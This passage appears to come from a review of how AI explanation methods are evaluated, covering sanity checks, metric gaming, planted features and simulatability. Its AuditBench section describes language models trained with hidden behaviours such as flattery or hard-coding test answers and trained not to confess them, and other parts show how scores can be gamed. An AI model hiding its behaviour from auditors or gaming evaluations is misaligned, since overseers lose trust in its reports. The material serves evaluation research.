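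Failing the check can also be ambiguous, because a correct map may change little when the network is randomised. In Binder and colleagues' example, the lake should stay unimportant when only the top layers are random, and for Yona and Greenfeld's digits, the correct map may be the same for both networks. Failure is most informative when the whole network is random and the correct maps for the trained and random networks would clearly differ.

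### Tuning an explainer to the check

Binder and colleagues predict that, beyond a certain point, an explainer can do better on the check only by becoming less faithful, for example by adding noise. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the trained and random maps have a correlation of r, and a developer adds independent noise to both, with v times the variance of the maps themselves. The expected correlation becomes roughly:

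r ÷ (1 + v)

Suppose the maps from the trained and randomised models have a correlation of 0.60. Adding independent noise to both maps lowers the correlation to 0.30 if the noise has the same variance as the original maps, and to 0.15 if it has three times that variance. Both drops count as improvements on the sanity check, even though noise makes up three quarters of the variance in the noisiest maps.

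The efficient version wouldn't reward noise that was equally strong in both maps, but it could reward noise that grew with the network's uncertainty, since a random network is usually less certain of its answer. An edge detector with such noise might score well while using nothing from the network except its confidence.

Little or no published work seems to tune an explainer directly to this check, so the prediction rests mainly on theory. Recent papers more often tune on something else and run the check afterwards. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises its maps, compares design choices by insertion, deletion and other scores, and then shows a sea lion's map losing its structure as the model's layers are randomised. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) trains an image classifier to produce its own stable maps and tests them the same way. Running the check after tuning can reveal a fault that the tuning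 missed.

A developer can still choose which version of the check to report. *qZACH-ViT* reports several similarity measures, which give conflicting results. One of them, cosine similarity, stays close to 1 for any two smooth maps without negative values. The four-patch maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their highest values are in different patches. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier, and only SSIM showed a change in the maps from its LRP-based method. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports rank and HOG correlations instead. *FedXCrop* (2026), which detects crop diseases in photographs, reports the result after each stage of randomisation.

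| Explainer | Result that suggests little change | Result that suggests a large change |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on digits (Sundararajan and Taly) | Rank correlation without signs: nearly 1.0 | Rank correlation with signs: 0.0 |
| Built-in map (*qZACH-ViT*) | Cosine: 0.963 | Overlap of the top 10% of patches: 0.109, where chance gives 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad on apple pictures (*FedXCrop*) | Rank correlation with the top two blocks random: 0.81 | Rank correlation with the whole network random: 0.26 |

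All of these papers report the less favourable result. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the check, and warns readers to consider this when interpreting how often its maps pointed to the diseased spots. The lower layers had not yet been randomised when the correlation was 0.81, so they may account for some of the maps' stability. Even so, the warning is useful, because a map that follows the texture of a leaf could highlight a diseased spot whether or not the classifier used that spot.

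## Testing explanations on measures the tuning did not touch

An explainer can pass a randomisation check and still highlight the wrong places. After tuning, a team therefore needs a test that it could not have tuned for and that distinguishes correct highlights from wrong ones. Zhou and Shah could tune directly for comprehensiveness and sufficiency because an explainer can compute both scores itself. A test is harder to tune for if it requires information the explainer lacks, such as the location of a clue the evaluator hid in the data or the question a user will ask next.

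A second fidelity score may share the first one's flaws. For example, if a classifier loses confidence whenever a sentence has no verb, an explainer that ranks verbs first can score well on both comprehensiveness and the deletion rank correlation.

### Planting a feature the model has to use

Evaluators can create an answer key by planting evidence in the data, as Zhou and Shah did to check their beam search. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a procedure of this kind, which works like this on film reviews:

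1. Reassign the labels at random, so that the original text no longer predicts them.
2. Add a known feature that matches the new labels, for example "Tuesday" at the start of every positive review and "Friday" at the start of every negative one.
3. Train a new model on the altered reviews and measure its accuracy on altered reviews it hasn't seen.
4. Run the explainer on the new model and measure how much importance it gives to the planted words.

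The accuracy in step 3 makes the answer key trustworthy. A model that ignores the planted words can only guess, so it is right about half the time. A model that uses them on a share u of the reviews and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of at most u + (1 − u) ÷ 2. A model with 95 per cent accuracy must therefore use the planted words on at least 90 per cent of the reviews.

The score in step 4 is:

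attribution share = importance of the planted feature ÷ importance of all features

with every importance number taken as positive. If an explainer gives "Tuesday" 0.30, "warm" 0.06, "beautifully" 0.04 and everything else zero, the share is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75 per cent.

In one test where the planted feature should have received all the importance, SHAP gave it 69 per cent. When the evidence lay in a text's articles ("a", "an" and "the"), attention gave them only 8.6 per cent of the weight, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. The target of 100 per cent is somewhat idealised, because a network can keep reacting slightly to words that don't help it. That could explain part of SHAP's shortfall, but not a result as poor as attention's.

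An earlier benchmark, from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), uses weaker ground truth. It compares pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and the evaluator knows in which of the two a feature should matter more, but not how much importance it should get. The comparisons still showed that some explainers tend to give too much importance to features that matter little.

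*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* recommends testing an explainer before relying on it, using a model known to depend on particular features. For example, a hospital worried that its classifier reads the labels on X-rays could add labels to its own X-rays, train a model that has to use them, and check whether the explainer finds them.

### Testing the scores on a transparent model

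Evaluators can also test explainers without planting anything, by using a model that people can already read. Dembinsky and colleagues list the models that researchers have used for this, including linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks with weights set by hand. Evaluators can also use these models to test fidelity scores, since a correct explanation should score well.

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested four scores in this way. They trained decision trees on synthetic pictures of circles, squares and crosses. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, here about single pixels, so the pixels checked along its path are exactly the ones it used. The explanation marked those pixels. One dataset had black backgrounds, so blacking out a region produced a fairly normal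 picture. The other had textured backgrounds, so the same change produced an out-of-distribution input.

| Score | Value the study treats as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

The first two scores correlate importance numbers with changes in the output. The other two are region perturbation, which is the removal score of Samek and colleagues, and infidelity, which is the squared-error score that AutoXAI uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use.

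Some of these failures may come from the answer key. Region perturbation measures how far the output falls as regions are removed, which depends on the tree and the picture, so a correct ranking need not score 1. Infidelity measures how well the importance numbers predict every change in the output, and no fixed list of numbers can predict them all for a tree whose output jumps. The tree's path also shows which pixels mattered but not how much, so the researchers based the importance numbers on how well each question had sorted the training data, though other numbers could also be defensible.

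The drop between the columns is better evidence. The explanations are equally correct about which pixels the trees used, yet both correlation scores fell sharply on textured backgrounds. According to the study, all four scores got worse, but region perturbation rose slightly. The study also describes a comparison by Anna Hedström and colleagues, who used no transparent model and instead checked whether ten fidelity measures met a list of stated conditions. Pixel flipping, another removal score, did best but not perfectly.

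*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) argues against using a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every input, even though they describe the model's whole reasoning. In its example, a model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. Several common scores check only whether an explanation has the right features in the right order. These scores would be the same if the coefficients were 0.51 and 0.49, so they can't show whether an explanation fits this model or a rather different one.

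### Planted and natural features

An explainer that finds the planted word "Tuesday" may still miss how an ordinary film-review classifier works. The planted word is short, always in the same place, and the only useful clue. An ordinary classifier combines many weak clues, several of which carry the same information, and the correct explanation may not be a short list of words. The evaluator has also trained a new model for the test, so a good result shows that the explainer can find the planted word in that model, but doesn't show that its explanation of the original model is right.

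Teams can tune to planted features too. If every test puts a watermark in the corner of the picture, an explainer that favours corners will score better. A team can prevent this by planting a different kind of feature for the final test. The kind they choose can change which method scores higher, as Zhou and Shah's beam search beat LIME on one kind of planted evidence and lost to it on others.

### Faults that nobody has named

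Planted features also make the search easier because the evaluator knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, where the evaluator doesn't know. They describe an engineer who receives a model for reading X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the picture.

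To build such a model, the team pasted a tag onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to X-rays that the network had assigned to other groups. If this moved more than 85 per cent of them into the pre-puberty group, the team counted the model as faulty. They counted a model as sound if tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds each moved fewer than 10 per cent of the X-rays.

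They compared saliency maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the sanity checks:

| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged X-ray, and a map marking only the tag (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on a tagged X-ray, and a map marking only the tag (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on an untagged X-ray (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

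Guided backpropagation was best at marking the tag when the model used it, but it also marked the tag when the model didn't use it, so an engineer who saw only the second map might reject a sound model. With a blurred background instead of a tag, all the explanation methods did poorly, even when the evaluators knew about the blur.

The last row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take it as evidence that an engineer who sees only untagged X-rays wouldn't notice the fault from the maps. By their own rule of thumb, though, 0.37 is weak similarity, so the gradient maps of the two models did differ. Some of the difference may be noise, which lowers SSIM. In any case, the engineer has no sound model to compare with the faulty one.

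The team then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some learned in advance that the model might rely on a spurious signal. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
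|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures. Only people who had both TCAV and the warning clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning. That is fair if working means getting people to reject the faulty model, but SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered that model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. The training pictures lowered both ratings, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

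*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explainers may be able to detect unknown spurious signals after all. It also compares explanations from models with and without the fault. Both conclusions can be right, because a statistical comparison may detect traces of the fault that a person looking at the map would miss.

### Predicting what the model will do

An evaluator can test an explanation without an answer key by asking someone to predict the model's behaviour with and without it:

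gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of simulation. In forward simulation, the observer reads an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the original output and predicts what the model will do when the input changes, for example when "warm" becomes "cold" in the film review. An explanation can pass the forward version by giving away the answer. Giving away the answer helps less in the counterfactual version, because the observer already knows it and has to predict the output for a changed input.

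Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, with or without its explanation, then predicted its answer to a related question. Their accuracy was 61.4 per cent without explanations and 63.4 per cent with them, a difference of about 14 correct predictions in 700 that could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

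Some explanations changed correct predictions into wrong ones. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't determine the model's answer. The gain was 6 points when the researchers made the related question by adding background facts to the original, and −2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote a new one, so a team could raise its result by choosing the questions.

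Language models cost less to use as observers than people do, but they gave a very different result. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. On questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the large gain may not reflect better understanding. The models could decline to predict, and without explanations the weaker one scored 40.5 per cent on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing. If declining counted as an error, explanations could have raised the score by making the model more willing to answer.

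Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found two other ways such tests can go wrong. Their observers were language models that predicted the outputs of text classifiers, and the researchers chose test texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. An observer that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, an observer given only the task and the class names scored above 70 per cent, so it must have predicted at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without any explanation. Adding explanations changed few predictions. The observers were mostly doing the classification task themselves and tended to find the same texts difficult.

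Evaluators can try to prevent this by replacing class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0". With the names hidden this way, Poché and colleagues tested a useless explanation that gives the name of the predicted class as the reason for the prediction. It scored higher than every real method of its type because it revealed which profession "Class 0" stood for. This resembles label encoding, except that the code consists of ordinary words. Poché and colleagues recommend including this explanation as a baseline, using several observers, and testing more often on the classifier's mistakes, where knowing the task helps least.

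Hong and Roth also caution that an explanation can improve people's predictions without being faithful.

### Finding hidden behaviour in language models

A developer may care more about finding a fault before release than about predicting answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with known faults. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, into models in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour.

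An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The researchers then added one tool at a time, including five that read or alter the model's activations.

These five tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. The average success rate was 46.9 per cent with the tools and 40.2 per cent without them. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The best tool used another language model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, and didn't look inside the tested model. With it, the investigator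 succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs.

The study also tested what happens after tuning on a proxy measure. Running the investigator for every design choice would have taken too many resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models by checking whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that produced such evidence still didn't help the investigator, which ignored some of them and followed false leads from others. In one case, a sparse autoencoder's output pointed to programming problems and their input formats, but the investigator never worked out that the model was hard-coding the answers to tests.

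The same autoencoder tool raised the investigator's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs on a model trained to oppose AI regulation. That model was one of the 12 used for development, so this isn't a held-out result. The published averages appear to include all 12, so they may slightly overstate the tools' performance.

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the faults in these models may be easier to find than faults that develop over a long training run, because narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network. Other planted tests have the same weakness.

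### A procedure for tuning and testing

The results of these studies and the failures of tuned scores suggest a complete procedure, though none of the studies tests one. Suppose a team wants to tune LIME for its film-review classifier.

1. **Fix the measurement first.** Before tuning, the team writes down how it will delete words, how many it will delete at each step, and how it will turn the results into a number. It can then no longer pick the settings that put its explainer ahead. If the settings it fixed are misleading, however, every later result will share the error. Averaging over several settings, as the Mean Resilience Rank does, makes this less likely.

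2. **Split the data into three parts.** The team tunes on one set of reviews, chooses the best version on another, and reports its score on the last. This removes the false gain from luck but not a bias in the score.

3. **Report every setting tried.** The list should include abandoned versions, and any other classifiers the team trained and explained. A reader can then see how much choice lay behind the published result. The list depends on honest record-keeping, and it leaves out choices that the team copied from earlier papers, whose authors may have tried many settings themselves.

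4. **Score explanations that should fail.** The team highlights random words, as many as LIME does, and scores them in the same way. This would have exposed Hsia and colleagues' wrapper. Running LIME on a randomised classifier can show whether its highlights depend on what the classifier learned. If a language model acts as the observer, the team should also include an explanation that only names the predicted class. An explainer that depends on the classifier but misdescribes it can pass all of these checks.

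5. **Keep one test out of reach.** This should be a planted feature or a test of use, not another removal score. It can reveal that a gain came from the classifier's reactions to deleted words. A planted word won't reveal how LIME handles subtler clues, and a test of use can reward an unfaithful explanation that happens to help.

6. **Decide when to stop.** The team might stop after two rounds in which the score on the second set of reviews rises by less than its standard error, and after ten rounds in any case. Such a rule limits the number of chances to exploit the score. It might also have ended the rewriting of the rice advice nearer its peak at round 3, provided that the score had tracked the experts' ratings. With a bad score, the rule can stop the team at a bad explanation.

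The team should run the reserved test once, after it finishes tuning. If it revises LIME after seeing the result and reruns the test, the test becomes part of the tuning. Suppose comprehensiveness has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, but the importance LIME gives to planted words hasn't changed. The team should report both results and say it has no evidence that LIME has become more faithful. If it wants to keep tuning, it can plant a different feature for the next test, which is much cheaper than recruiting new people for a test of use.
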